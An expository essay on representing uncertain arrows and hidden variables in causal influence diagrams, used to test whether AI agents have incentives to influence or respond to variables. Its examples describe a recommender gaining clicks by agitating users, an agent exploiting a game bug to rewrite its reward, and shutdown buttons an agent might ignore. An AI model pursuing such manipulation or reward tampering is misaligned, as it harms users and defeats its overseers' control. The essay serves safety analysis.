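# Representing structural uncertainty in causal diagrams of AI agents

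## How diagrams of agents work and what a modeler may not know

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for what an agent can observe, decide and affect, and for what it is trying to maximise. Its arrows show which of these influence which others. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s and 1980s to help people make better decisions. AI safety researchers draw the situation of an AI system that pursues some objective to work out what the system would gain from knowing or changing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) developed the version that most later research on incentives builds on. A recent example of its use is *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which formalises the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

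A typical conclusion from such a diagram is that a recommender system has no incentive to change its user's opinions. Much of the method's appeal is that an engineer can reach this conclusion without measuring how strongly one part of the system influences another. But the conclusion depends on the arrows being right, and the person drawing them often does not know whether they are. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which nodes and arrows the correct diagram has, rather than about the numbers attached to them.

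### From equations to diagrams

The diagrams are based on structural causal models, a framework developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which determines its value from its direct causes and an unobserved random input. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives an example with a sprinkler and a lawn. The sprinkler S is on (S = 1) or off (S = 0) with equal probability. The lawn's health H depends on S and on a random input that represents the type of grass. Nine times in ten, the grass is a type that is healthy exactly when the sprinkler is on; otherwise, it is healthy exactly when the sprinkler is off. The graph of this model has a single arrow, S → H.

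In observations of the garden, the sprinkler is on 90% of the time when the lawn is healthy, but laying healthy turf does not switch the sprinkler on. Pearl's do-operator distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. The intervention do(H = 1) replaces the equation for H with the constant 1 and leaves every other equation alone. After do(H = 1), the sprinkler is still on with probability 0.5, whereas after do(S = 1), the lawn is healthy with probability 0.9. The observational data would fit an arrow from H to S just as well as one from S to H, but only S → H gives the right probabilities after an intervention. The direction matters because incentives concern what an agent could bring about by acting.

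If an agent controls the sprinkler, S becomes a decision node, which has no equation until the agent chooses one. The equation it chooses is its policy. The modeler adds a utility node U, equal to 1 if the lawn is healthy and 0 if not, and assumes that the agent maximises the expected value of U. The lawn is a chance node, meaning a variable that is neither a decision nor a utility. Arrows into chance and utility nodes stand for causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, meaning that the agent knows the value of the variable the arrow comes from when it decides.

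With no information link, the best policy is to leave the sprinkler on, for an expected utility of 0.9. If the modeler gives the type of grass its own node T, with an arrow to H and an information link to S, the agent can match the setting to the grass every time, and its expected utility rises to 1.

The graph has only nodes and arrows. The model, which Everitt and colleagues call a structural causal influence model, adds the equations and the probabilities of the random inputs. Once the agent picks a policy, the model becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and the do-operator applies to it as before.

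### Three incentives and how to test for them

The tests use d-separation, a way of telling from a graph alone which variables can carry information about which others, given what one already knows. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) borrows an example from Pearl in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm prompts a security company to call. In the chain burglar → alarm → call, a call is evidence of a burglar. But a homeowner who has already heard the alarm learns nothing more about burglars from the call, because the call depends only on the alarm. Knowing the middle node blocks the path, both in a chain like this one and in a fork, where the middle node is a common cause of the other two.

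When two arrows meet head to head, as in burglar → alarm ← earthquake, knowing the middle node connects the outer two instead of separating them. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent, but once the alarm is known to have sounded, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. Two nodes are d-separated, given a set of known variables, if every path between them is blocked. A path is blocked if it contains a chain or fork whose middle node is known, or a head-to-head meeting where neither the middle node nor anything downstream of it is known. Nodes that are not d-separated are d-connected.

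The tests below apply to diagrams with a single decision. These can include diagrams of reinforcement learning agents, because the choice of a whole policy can count as one decision.

**Value of information.** A variable has value of information if the agent can reach a higher expected utility by knowing it than by not knowing it. In the garden, the type of grass has a value of information of 0.1. Only variables that are not downstream of the decision qualify, because nobody can observe a consequence before acting. To test a variable X, draw an information link from X to the decision D if there is none. Then check whether X is d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of D, given D and the agent's other observations:

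X ⊥ U_D | (Pa(D) ∪ {D}) \ {X}

U_D is the set of those utility nodes, and Pa(D) is the set of nodes with an arrow into D. If the separation holds, X has no value of information.

Everitt and colleagues apply this to an imaginary university that trains a model to predict applicants' grades. In their diagram, race influences which high school a student attends, the high school influences the student's education, and education influences the grade. The predictor sees the high school and the student's gender, and its utility is the prediction's accuracy. The high school can have value of information, since a path leads from it through education and grade to accuracy. Gender has none because nothing connects it to the grade in this diagram.

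An agent has a **response incentive** on a variable if every optimal policy makes the decision depend causally on that variable. The agent need not observe the variable, which can lie further upstream. To test for a response incentive, we delete the information links from all observations that have no value of information according to the first test, since an optimal policy can ignore them. We then look for a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from the variable to the decision. For the grade predictor, this removes the link from gender but keeps the link from high school, so the path race → high school → predicted grade remains. The diagram therefore allows a response incentive on race but not on gender.

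Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. If there is one on race, every optimal predictor is counterfactually unfair, meaning that for some applicants a different race would have led to a different prediction. But a designer wants a response incentive on a shutdown button. A response incentive is also distinct from value of information. If the university's designers remove the response incentive on race by withholding the high school from the predictor, race gains value of information, because the high school had made it redundant.

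**Control incentive.** The term is short for instrumental control incentive, and it means that the agent can gain utility by influencing a given variable. The formal definition uses a counterfactual inside a counterfactual. Take the value that X would have had under some other decision d, feed that value into the model while D itself stays as it was, and see whether expected utility changes. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and in some situation the agent may face,

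E[U with X as it would be under d | Pa(D)] ≠ E[U | Pa(D)].

The test is simpler than the definition: look for a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

The standard example is a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions. Because a path runs from the posts through the influenced opinions to the utility, the diagram allows a control incentive on those opinions. For instance, the recommender might get more clicks by making users more emotional, if emotional users click more predictably. It would also benefit from setting the opinions the user held beforehand, but its decision cannot affect them, so it has no control incentive on them.

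Side effects do not count either. If the posts changed something on which no utility depends, the test would be negative however large the change. "No control incentive" therefore means that the system gains nothing through that variable, although it may still change it.

### What a test can settle

All three tests are sound and complete. As Carey explains, a test is sound if, whenever it excludes an incentive, the incentive is absent from every model with that graph. It is complete if it excludes the incentive whenever the graph alone permits that conclusion. So if a complete test does not exclude an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it.

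The soundness proof for the control incentive is short. If no directed path runs from D through X to a utility node, then either D cannot change X or X cannot change the utility, so replacing X with the value it would have had under another decision leaves the utility unchanged. The completeness proof builds a model for any graph that has such a path. Every variable on the path copies the one before it, and all variables off the path are set to zero. The decision, 0 or 1, then reaches the utility unchanged, so the only optimal choice is 1. Replacing X with the value it would have had under the choice 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0, so the model has a control incentive on X.

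Value of information needed a more elaborate construction because d-connection guarantees only that X and the utility can be statistically dependent, and that dependence need not affect how well the agent can do. In their 2019 proof, Everitt and colleagues set the utility equal to the product of the decision and a hidden random sign, each of which is 1 or −1. An agent that sees X can work out the sign and get a utility of 1 every time, while one that doesn't can only guess and averages 0.

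So a positive result is weak evidence of an incentive, because it shows only that some choice of equations would produce one, possibly a choice as contrived as the copying model. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it. A known theorem says that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all models, and the 2019 paper suggests that it could probably be adapted to incentives. That would make positive results more informative, but the tests still wouldn't measure an incentive's strength, so a graph would look the same whether the pull on user opinions was weak or overwhelming.

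A negative result is strong because it holds for every model with that graph, and safety arguments naturally rely on it. The equation for B can use A only if the graph has an arrow from A to B, and even then it may ignore A. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) makes the same point about causal diagrams in general, that their assumptions lie in the missing arrows.

The conclusion that the grade predictor has no response incentive on gender depends on the absence of one arrow. Everitt and colleagues assume that gender has no effect on performance among their imaginary students. Adding an arrow from gender to grade would make gender useful for the prediction. The first step of the response test would then no longer remove gender's information link, and the diagram would allow a response incentive on gender.

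A cautious modeler can draw every doubtful arrow between causes and effects, provided that the arrows form no cycle, though this approach does not work for every kind of arrow. The true model is still compatible with the fuller graph, so an extra cause-and-effect arrow can cause a false alarm but cannot hide a real problem. With enough extra arrows, however, the tests rule out nothing.

Information links are different, because drawing one means claiming that the agent has access to the variable. Suppose the modeler draws a link from a direct measure of each student's education to the grade predictor, wrongly believing that the predictor sees it. Knowing the education would block the path from high school to grade, so the test would show no value of information in the high school. But the actual predictor, which doesn't see that measure, would be relying on the high school.

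### Unknown numbers and unknown arrows

A negative result holds for every possible set of equations and probabilities, so a modeler can rely on it without knowing the numbers, which are usually missing. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the premise that a learning agent has no access to the fully specified model and works from the assumptions in its diagram, which are compatible with many different models.

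Modelers can also represent this kind of ignorance in the diagram. In an appendix to the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that does not know how a variable X depends on its causes. They add an unobserved node Θ with an arrow into X, and give Θ a prior probability distribution. The value of Θ determines how X depends on its other causes. Because there is no information link from Θ to the decision, the agent has to learn about Θ from what it does observe. They use this method to diagram a reinforcement learning problem in which the agent does not yet know how its actions change the state of the world.

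A recent extension by Benthall and Lujan (2026), *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, goes further by allowing variables without causes for which the modeler supplies no probability distribution. Both devices let the modeler specify fewer numbers, but they still require a graph as part of the definition.

The modeler does need to know the diagram's structure. Everitt and colleagues, who developed the method, write that "the causal relationships between variables must be known", and that causal models in general share this difficulty. They argue that the problem is smaller when designing incentives, because many causal relationships follow directly from the designer's choices about the agent and its objective. According to the 2019 paper, the rough structure is often known or can be guessed with confidence, and when it can't be, the analysis is simple enough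 to repeat for several possible structures.

Appealing to design choices works well for the parts of the system that the designer builds. Whoever writes the recommender knows which data it receives and whether its reward depends on clicks. But the conclusion about manipulation depends on the arrows from posts to opinions and from opinions to clicks. Whether those arrows belong in the diagram depends on how people behave, which design documents don't record.

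Designers can sometimes remove an arrow by procedure. The 2019 paper discusses a question-answering system whose reward depends on whether its answers prove correct. People read the answers, so an answer can change the world. For example, if a respected system predicts a company's bankruptcy, the prediction may frighten off investors and cause the bankruptcy. This path from answer to world to reward allows the system to have a control incentive on the state of the world. Stuart Armstrong proposed flipping a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with the facts and sets the reward. Either way, one arrow of the path is missing, so the incentive is gone. The design ensures this structure only as long as people follow the procedure. If an employee reads the stored answers before the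 machine has graded them, the arrow from answer to world returns.

Even a fully artificial environment can contain causal connections that its designers never suspected. Players have shown that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game makes the game run arbitrary code. In principle, an agent could use this to rewrite its own reward without finishing the game, as Everitt and colleagues point out. A diagram based on the game's intended rules would omit the arrow from the agent's moves to the reward mechanism. The reply that appeals to the designer's choices seems right about intended connections but weak on unintended ones, which are the most important for safety analysis to find.

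Carey, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, is more guarded in the later thesis. The tests suit situations where experts know which variables influence which but not by how much. Sometimes experts know too little about the structure to apply the tests, and sometimes they have enough experimental data to measure fairness or safety directly, without a graph. Some situations do not fit a fixed graph because which variables exist or interact depends on what happened earlier.

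A modeler may be unsure of a diagram's structure in several ways. The modeler may doubt a single arrow, and records of the agent's behaviour may not show whether it belongs. Two variables may share a common cause that the modeler cannot observe, which the diagram can include as a latent node. The available data may fit several graphs equally well, as can happen with the records of loan applicants. How one variable responds to its causes may depend on how another variable responds to its own. Ordinary diagrams leave out this dependence, but extra "mechanism nodes" can represent it. It may be unclear which parts of a system are agents with their own goals, and so which nodes to draw as decisions. An agent may act on mistaken beliefs about its situation, so predicting its behaviour requires a subjective diagram, which shows what the agent believes, as well as the modeler's own. A safety theorem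 may hold only under background assumptions that the real system violates. A language model agent may also draw the diagram itself and revise it as it goes.

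## A missing arrow that watching the agent cannot reveal

An appendix to Carey's thesis and the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues both contain a small example of an arrow whose presence is uncertain. An agent makes a decision D, which is 0 or 1, and a chance variable W copies it, so W = D always. The utility U is either W + D or 2D. The correct graph has an arrow from W to U in the first case but not in the second.

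The letters could describe a simplified recommender. Let D = 1 be a provocative post and D = 0 a neutral one, let W = 1 mean that the user becomes agitated, and let U be the number of clicks. In the agitation model, U = W + D, so a provocative post gets one click directly and another because agitated people click more. In the direct model, U = 2D, so the post gets both clicks directly and the agitation is a side effect.

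Suppose the recommender chooses the provocative post with probability q. In both models, (D, W, U) is then (1, 1, 2) with probability q and (0, 0, 0) otherwise. Changing the policy only changes q, so the two models have the same joint distribution under every policy. We therefore can't tell them apart from logs of the recommender's behaviour, however long the logs are or however many policies we try.

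Yet only the agitation model has a control incentive on W. In both models, the best choice is D = 1, which earns two clicks. To apply the definition, take the value W would have had under the other decision, which is 0, and feed it in while D stays at 1. The agitation model then gives 0 + 1 = 1 click, and the direct model still gives 2. An experimenter who could set W by hand would see this difference:

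| D | W | How this combination arises | Clicks if U = W + D | Clicks if U = 2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The recommender chooses D = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | The recommender chooses D = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | D = 1, and someone sets W to 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | D = 0, and someone sets W to 1 | 1 | 0 |

The thesis also states that W has positive value of control in the agitation model. A variable has value of control if the agent could get more expected utility by choosing that variable's equation along with its own policy. If W can only be 0 or 1, the statement is wrong, because the recommender already gets W = 1 and D = 1 by choosing the provocative post, and no equation for W can raise the utility above 2. The example limits D to 0 and 1 but doesn't list the possible values of W. If W could also be 2, for an enraged user, control over W would raise the utility to 3 and the statement would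 be true. The control incentive exists in either case.

### Why decision analysts accept both diagrams

The direct diagram is not a mistake by at least one standard. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013, originally from 1994) uses the name "causal influence diagram" for something weaker than the diagrams in AI safety research. It requires that once the values of a variable's parents are fixed, the choice of decision makes no further difference to that variable.

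Heckerman and Shachter's condition requires more than an ordinary influence diagram does. Suppose someone bets on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whichever side they pick, so a diagram of probabilities alone can leave out the arrow from the bet to the win. The condition requires that arrow, because on any particular toss the bet determines whether the person wins.

But the condition does not restore the arrow from W to U. In the direct diagram, U's only parent is D. Once D is fixed, no other decision can change U, so the diagram meets the condition even if half of the clicks come from agitation.

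This relies on the view in Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* that causation is relative to the available decisions. In their main example, a person decides whether to smoke, and both smoking and genotype affect lung cancer. Genotype does not count as a cause while whether to smoke is the only decision, but it does once gene therapy is an option. On this view, W is a cause of U in both of Carey's models because U never changes unless W does, and U is a cause of W by the same reasoning. Heckerman and Shachter point out that this kind of symmetry disappears once a separate decision controls one variable without affecting the other.

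Their 1994 paper defines such a decision, called a set decision. For W, the options are "set W to 0", "set W to 1" and "do nothing". If the agitation model is true, adding this decision makes the direct diagram fail the condition, because the clicks now vary even with D fixed at 1. If every chance variable with an outgoing arrow has a set decision, and the diagram has no superfluous arrows, then all its arrows must be causal.

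The weaker notion is enough for someone who only has to choose D, because either diagram gives them the right answer. In *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, Heckerman (2013) counts it as an advantage that a person can often decide well without finding out whether every dependency is causal. Defining a control incentive requires a stronger notion, because the definition refers to the combination D = 1 and W = 0, which no choice of D produces.

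The difference between the two models matters if the system changes, even though the recommender chooses the same post in both and the logs before the change would be identical. Heckerman and Shachter see no benefit in recognising causes where nobody can intervene, but a change to the system can make intervention possible. Suppose the operator bans provocative posts, so that D = 0, and also gives the recommender control over notifications that can agitate users. Agitating them would then gain the recommender a click in the agitation model but nothing in the direct model.

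The direct model's recommender still harms users by agitating every one of them, though it gains nothing from doing so. D and W are perfect proxies here, and Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, warn that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if some variables act as proxies for others.

The experiment that separates the models may also be harder to run than the table suggests, because it has to change W without affecting clicks in any other way. Heckerman and Shachter give the example of testing whether wealth makes a person happy by giving them a large sum of money and telling them it was stolen. Most people would mind, so the gift would affect happiness directly as well as through wealth. Similarly, an experimenter might calm users with a soothing video, but watching it takes time they could have spent clicking. Clicks would fall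 even if the direct model were true, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the arrow exists.

### Three ways to write down a doubtful arrow

The simplest option is to draw the arrow. *Causal Effect Identification in Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs and Gated Models* (2016) states the usual convention that an edge belongs in a graph if a direct association is possible, even if it holds only for some values of the variables. A graph with the arrow W → U therefore fits both of Carey's models, even though W does not appear in the equation U = 2D. Under the control test, the path D → W → U then allows a control incentive on W.

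A modeler can also keep both graphs as candidates and run the test on each, concluding that there may be a control incentive on W if the arrow exists and that there is none if it doesn't. This keeps the doubt visible, but each independent doubtful arrow doubles the number of graphs, so ten of them give 1,024 graphs. The modeler can attach weights to the graphs, as in the later case of the loan applicant, though the weights may hardly affect the choice of action. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) shows that averaging over two graphs barely changes the chosen action when the best actions under each are close together. In Carey's pair, the best actions are the same, although the incentives differ.

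The third option is a single diagram with an extra chance node, a switch Z, that turns the arrow on. Let Z be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let

U = D + Z·W + (1 − Z)·D.

This model is the agitation model when Z = 1 and the direct model when Z = 0. Its graph has arrows from D, W and Z to U and from D to W. If the recommender does not know which model is true, there is no information link from Z to D.

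Choosing D = 1 gives 1 + Z + (1 − Z) = 2 clicks whatever the value of Z, and choosing D = 0 gives none, so the best policy is still to choose D = 1. Forcing W to 0 under that policy changes the number of clicks to 1 + 0 + (1 − Z) = 2 − Z, which has an expected value of 2 − p. This lowers expected utility by p, so the model has a control incentive on W whenever p is greater than zero.

What that loss means depends on what the switch represents. If Z takes a new value for each user, p is the share of users who click more when agitated, and the recommender loses p clicks per user on average. If Z represents the modeler's doubt about a fixed fact, then forcing W to 0 loses either one click every time or none at all. In this second case, p = 0.01 means a 1% chance of a full-strength incentive, not a certain but very weak one.

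Logs of the recommender's behaviour do not change p. Each record is equally likely under both settings of the switch, so Bayes' rule returns the prior. A single clean experiment with D = 1 and W set to 0 would reveal Z, because the result is one click if Z = 1 and two if Z = 0.

Switches are familiar in probabilistic modelling. Microsoft's *Causal inference with Infer.NET* uses one to choose between a model in which A causes B and a model in which B causes A. *Extending Factor Graphs so as to Unify Directed and Undirected Graphical Models* (2012) describes a switch that selects which of two variables is the parent of a third, as Z selects between W and D for the second click. According to that paper, ordinary directed graphs cannot express all the independences that such a switch creates. In the recommender's graph, the arrow W → U is present whatever the value of Z, and only the equation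 shows that it has no effect when Z = 0.

For the control test, therefore, adding a switch has the same result as drawing the arrow. The modeler gains the number p and a place to record whether the agent knows the answer. A notation called gates keeps more of the structure by marking the part of the graph that applies only for certain values of a switch. *Causality with Gates* (Winn, 2012) extends d-separation to graphs with gates.

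### When drawing the arrow is the cautious choice

Many safety claims are about the absence of an incentive. MONA, for example, is a training method that rewards an agent's action for its immediate results and an overseer's approval, but leaves out later rewards. *MONA* (2025) uses the control test to prove that the agent has no control incentive on any state or reward after the current step, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one on all of them. The proof relies on missing arrows. If overseers waited to see how an action turned out before approving it, there would be an arrow from a later state to the approval. The path from the action through that state to the approval would then allow a control incentive on the state.

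Someone who is unsure whether overseers wait should draw the arrow. This follows from the definitions. A graph allows an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it. Let G be the graph without the doubtful arrow and G⁺ the graph with it.

1. Any model with graph G is also a model with graph G⁺, because the equation for the variable at the arrow's head can ignore the extra parent.
2. The agent observes the same things in both cases, so it has the same possible policies, the same optimal ones and the same incentives.
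3. If the test on G⁺ excludes an incentive, no model with G⁺ has it, and so no model with G has it either.

A negative result on the fuller graph therefore holds whether or not the arrow exists, while a negative result on G covers only the case where the arrow is absent. The argument works for any number of doubtful arrows, as long as adding them all creates no cycle. If the modeler is unsure of an arrow's direction, drawing it both ways would create a cycle, so each direction needs its own candidate graph.

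Value of information is also an exception, because an added arrow can place a variable downstream of the decision, where the test for it does not apply. The modeler then has to test the other graph separately.

### Doubtful information links

The second step of the argument fails for arrows into the decision. A chance variable's equation can ignore a parent, but an agent that gains a useful observation will use it, because it chooses the policy that maximises expected utility. So adding an information link to the diagram can change the optimal policies, and therefore the incentives.

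Suppose a moderation system decides whether to remove a post, and half of all posts are abusive. The system sees whether users have reported the post, which correctly indicates whether it is abusive nine times in ten. It gets a utility of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Its best policy is to follow the reports, which gives an expected utility of 0.9. Without them it could only guess, with an expected utility of 0.5. The reports therefore have a value of information of 0.4, and every optimal policy responds to them. That could be a problem, since organised groups can file false reports.

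Suppose the modeler wrongly believes that the system also sees whether the post is abusive, perhaps from the verdict of an infallible reviewer, and draws that information link. In the resulting diagram, the best policy is to follow the post's true status, which gives an expected utility of 1 and makes the reports redundant. The only path from the reports to the utility that doesn't go through the decision runs through the true status, and knowing that status blocks it. The test therefore deletes the link from the reports and finds no response incentive on them, even though the real system follows the reports every time.

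Leaving out doubtful links is no safer. If the modeler omits the link that starts at the reports, the diagram has no path from them to the decision, and the test again rules out a response incentive that the real system has.

One remedy is to analyse the diagram both with and without the arrow. Decision analysts do something similar when they check how much their advice depends on a model. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) includes the case where the decision maker turns out to observe an uncertain variable before deciding.

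Another remedy is to replace the doubtful information link with an ordinary doubtful arrow by adding a node V for what the system receives from the reviewer. A definite information link runs from V to the decision, and a doubtful arrow runs from the post's true status to V. V equals the true status if the verdict arrives and is always blank otherwise. The system observes V in both cases, so the argument for drawing the doubtful arrow applies again. The system no longer observes the true status directly, so the path from the reports through the true status to the utility stays open, and the test correctly allows a response incentive on the reports.

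When there is only one decision, this difficulty does not affect the test for control incentives. The test looks for paths that start at the decision, and in a graph without cycles such a path can never return to the decision through a mistaken information link. The problem does affect value of information, response incentives and value of control. The test Everitt and colleagues give for value of control first deletes the links from observations that have no value of information, then looks for a directed path from a variable to a utility node. With the wrongly drawn link, the moderation diagram has no such path from the reports, although the real system could raise its expected utility from 0.9 to 1 by making the reports always accurate.

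### Claims that need an influence to exist

Some safety claims require an influence to be present. For example, Everitt and colleagues note that designers may want a shutdown button to influence an agent. Suppose the button sends a signal to a receiver that the agent observes, and the agent loses utility if it carries on after someone presses the button. Suppose also that nobody has checked whether the receiver still picks up the signal.

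If the modeler draws the arrow from the button to the receiver, the diagram contains a path from the button to the decision and so allows a response incentive on the button. But if the receiver is broken, the agent cannot respond to the button. The cautious choice here is to leave the arrow out. The test then excludes the response incentive, so the engineers can see that the agent's obedience depends on a connection they have not checked.

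Even if engineers confirmed every arrow, the graph would not show that the agent will stop. The same graph also fits a model in which the utility does not depend on the button, so the agent has no reason to respond to it. To show that an influence exists, engineers need to know something about the equations or run an experiment, such as pressing the button. Theorems about safe shutdown, which a later case examines, therefore require assumptions beyond the graph.

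### False alarms and the strength of an incentive

Drawing every doubtful arrow causes false alarms. In the extreme case, a modeler orders the variables and draws an arrow from each one to every later one. The control test then allows a control incentive on every chance variable that comes after the decision and before a utility. If the direct model is true, even a single extra arrow from W to U produces a false alarm about agitation.

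A false alarm may lead engineers to redesign a system to remove an incentive that was never there. Carey points out that the redesigned system might not perform as well as the less safe original. Testing one arrow with an experiment may cost less than the redesign, so it makes sense to test first the arrows whose removal would change the conclusion.

Even a true alarm gives no idea of how much the agent would gain, since the tests, in Carey's words, "can only address the presence of incentives rather than their strength". A small change to the example makes this concrete. Let W = D as before, and let

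U = a·W + (2 − a)·D,

where a is a number between 0 and 2. The direct model has a = 0 and the agitation model has a = 1. Since W always equals D, the utility is 2D for every a, so the logs are the same for all of these models. Forcing W to 0 when D = 1 costs the recommender exactly a clicks. The control test separates a = 0 from everything else, but it gives the same result for a = 0.001 as for a = 2.

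A weak incentive with a = 0.01 and a switch with p = 0.01 both give an expected loss of 0.01 clicks. An experiment would tell them apart, because the weak incentive produces 1.99 clicks every time, while the fixed switch produces either 1 or 2. A safety analyst should report the probability that the arrow exists separately from the size of its effect, since the expected loss combines them.

The wording of the MONA theorem also goes further than its proof. The theorem states that the agent "has" control incentives on the current state and its rewards, but the lemma used to prove this establishes only that the diagram allows them. The reassuring half of the theorem, about later states, does not have this weakness.

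Strength matters for shutdown too. Carey found that safety there depends on exactly how one variable responds to another, and an agent that sped up when someone pressed the button would also have a response incentive. Measuring strength is harder than reading a graph. In the recommender example, an experimenter could choose D = 1 and set W to 0, because nothing is random. In general, the definition combines the agent's actual decision with the value W would have had under a different decision. No single run of the system shows both, and Carey notes that such quantities are sometimes impossible to determine from data, even in principle. Researchers would have to assume that certain variables are independent or find definitions that are easier to test.

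## A medical AI with an unknown world model: latent nodes and bounds

In the recommender example, the logs covered every variable and the modeler was unsure only about one arrow. A modeler may also suspect that two variables share an unrecorded cause. For example, patients who look after themselves may have both better blood pressure and a better chance of recovery. The two would then be correlated in the records even if blood pressure had no effect on recovery.

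The modeler can draw this suspicion by adding a latent node L with arrows L → X and L → Y, or by leaving L out and joining X and Y with a two-headed arrow, X ↔ Y, which means that some hidden variable influences both. Both heads count for d-separation, so the path X ↔ Y ← W has a head-to-head meeting at Y.

Statisticians call the step from the larger diagram to the smaller one latent projection. *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (Evans, 2014) shows how to handle a hidden variable that has causes of its own. The modeler draws arrows from each of the hidden variable's causes directly to each of its effects, then deletes the arrows into the hidden variable. The modeler can reverse a projection by replacing each two-headed arrow with a new hidden parent of the two variables it connects, as *Markov equivalence of marginalized local independence graphs* (2018) does for graphs of processes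 that unfold over time.

A hidden common cause cannot create a control incentive, because the control test requires a directed path from the decision, and no such path can pass through a hidden variable that has no causes.

Value of information and response incentives are different. In the grade predictor's diagram, nothing connected gender to the grade, so the test excluded a response incentive on gender. Suppose applicants come from several countries that differ in average grades and in the share of women who apply, and nobody recorded the country. A two-headed arrow then joins gender and grade. Gender now carries information about the grade, so the diagram allows a response incentive on gender, even though gender still doesn't affect anyone's grade.

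A modeler who is unsure about a hidden common cause should draw it, for the same reason as with an ordinary doubtful arrow.

### What disappears with the hidden variables

Hidden variables are often the ones that matter for safety. A recommender's operator can log posts and clicks but rarely the user's opinions. Projecting opinions out of the diagram posts → opinions → clicks leaves posts → clicks. Latent projection preserves which of the remaining variables lie upstream of which, so the control test gives the same answer for each of them as before. But the diagram no longer has a node for opinions, so a modeler can't use it to check whether the recommender gains by changing them. Modelers should therefore keep a latent node for any hidden variable that the agent ought not to change.

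Two-headed arrows also obscure how many hidden causes there are. Three variables that copy one hidden coin always agree. Suppose instead that there are three independent hidden coins, one shared by each pair of variables. To always match the second variable, the first can depend only on the coin they share, but to always match the third, it can depend only on a different coin. So the three can always agree only if they never vary.

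Both situations project to the same graph, with a two-headed arrow between each pair of variables. Evans proves that ordinary graphs cannot represent all such differences, no matter how many kinds of edges they have, and introduces edges that join three or more variables.

A modeler who reads only independences off the smaller diagram can miss other restrictions on the data. For example, suppose the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄ has a hidden common cause of X₂ and X₄. By d-separation, X₁ is independent of X₃ given X₂. The diagram also implies a Verma constraint, which requires the sum over x₂ of P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) to be the same for every x₁. Data that violate this constraint rule out the diagram even if the independence holds.

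In other cases, projecting out the unobserved variables leaves nothing to test. A hidden Markov model, for example, has an unobserved state that changes from step to step and produces one reading at each step. According to *Margins of discrete Bayesian networks* (2015), projecting out the states joins all the readings in a single edge, and the resulting model fits any data.

Evans still sees a use for leaving hidden variables out of a diagram. To calculate with a latent node, a modeler usually has to assume something about it, such as how many values it can take, and the assumption may be implausible or impossible to test. A modeler who knows only that a hidden cause may exist assumes less by drawing a two-headed arrow instead.

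### Hidden from the modeler or from the agent

The modeler cannot observe a latent node, but the agent may be able to, and the information links show whether it can.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that might interfere with the process that produces their reward. In the running example, an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around a grid, gaining reward for diamonds in a goal area and losing reward for rocks there. An agent that knows the rules can choose each action from the current state alone.

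For an agent that doesn't know the rules, the diagram adds two hidden parameters, which work like the node Θ from the 2019 paper. One determines how actions change the state, and the other determines which states earn reward. Neither has an information link to any action, but the second action has links from the earlier states, actions and rewards, because these are evidence about the parameters.

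The designer of such an agent may know the reward parameter even if the agent doesn't. An agent may also know something that the modeler doesn't. For example, if a recommender reads private messages that an outside analyst cannot see, the analyst should draw the messages as a latent node with an information link to the recommender's decision.

A modeler who confuses the two kinds of ignorance may draw a wrong information link, which poses the same danger as in the moderation example. For instance, links from both parameters to the second action would hide the value of the information in earlier rewards.

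### Two models behind the same records

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer can use an AI's past behaviour to predict its choices in new circumstances. They assume that the AI acts as if it used an internal structural causal model, its world model, to choose the decision with the highest expected utility.

In the paper's example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Its utility Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. Blood pressure Z is also 0 or 1. A latent variable L stands for everything else about the patient, such as fitness and attitude to health. L is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and it influences both Z and Y. The diagram without L has arrows to Y from the treatment and from Z, plus the two-headed arrow Z ↔ Y.

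The AI has learned exactly how often patients recover under each treatment. Its operators now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1 regardless of L. In the table, model A is the actual environment and model B is another model that the AI may have learned. Both models have the same graph, whereas the candidate graphs differ in the later loan applicant case.

| L | Z without the drug | Y without the drug, treatment 0 (A and B) | Y without the drug, treatment 1 (A and B) | Y with the drug, treatment 0 (A) | Y with the drug, treatment 1 (A) | Y with the drug, treatment 0 (B) | Y with the drug, treatment 1 (B) |
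|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

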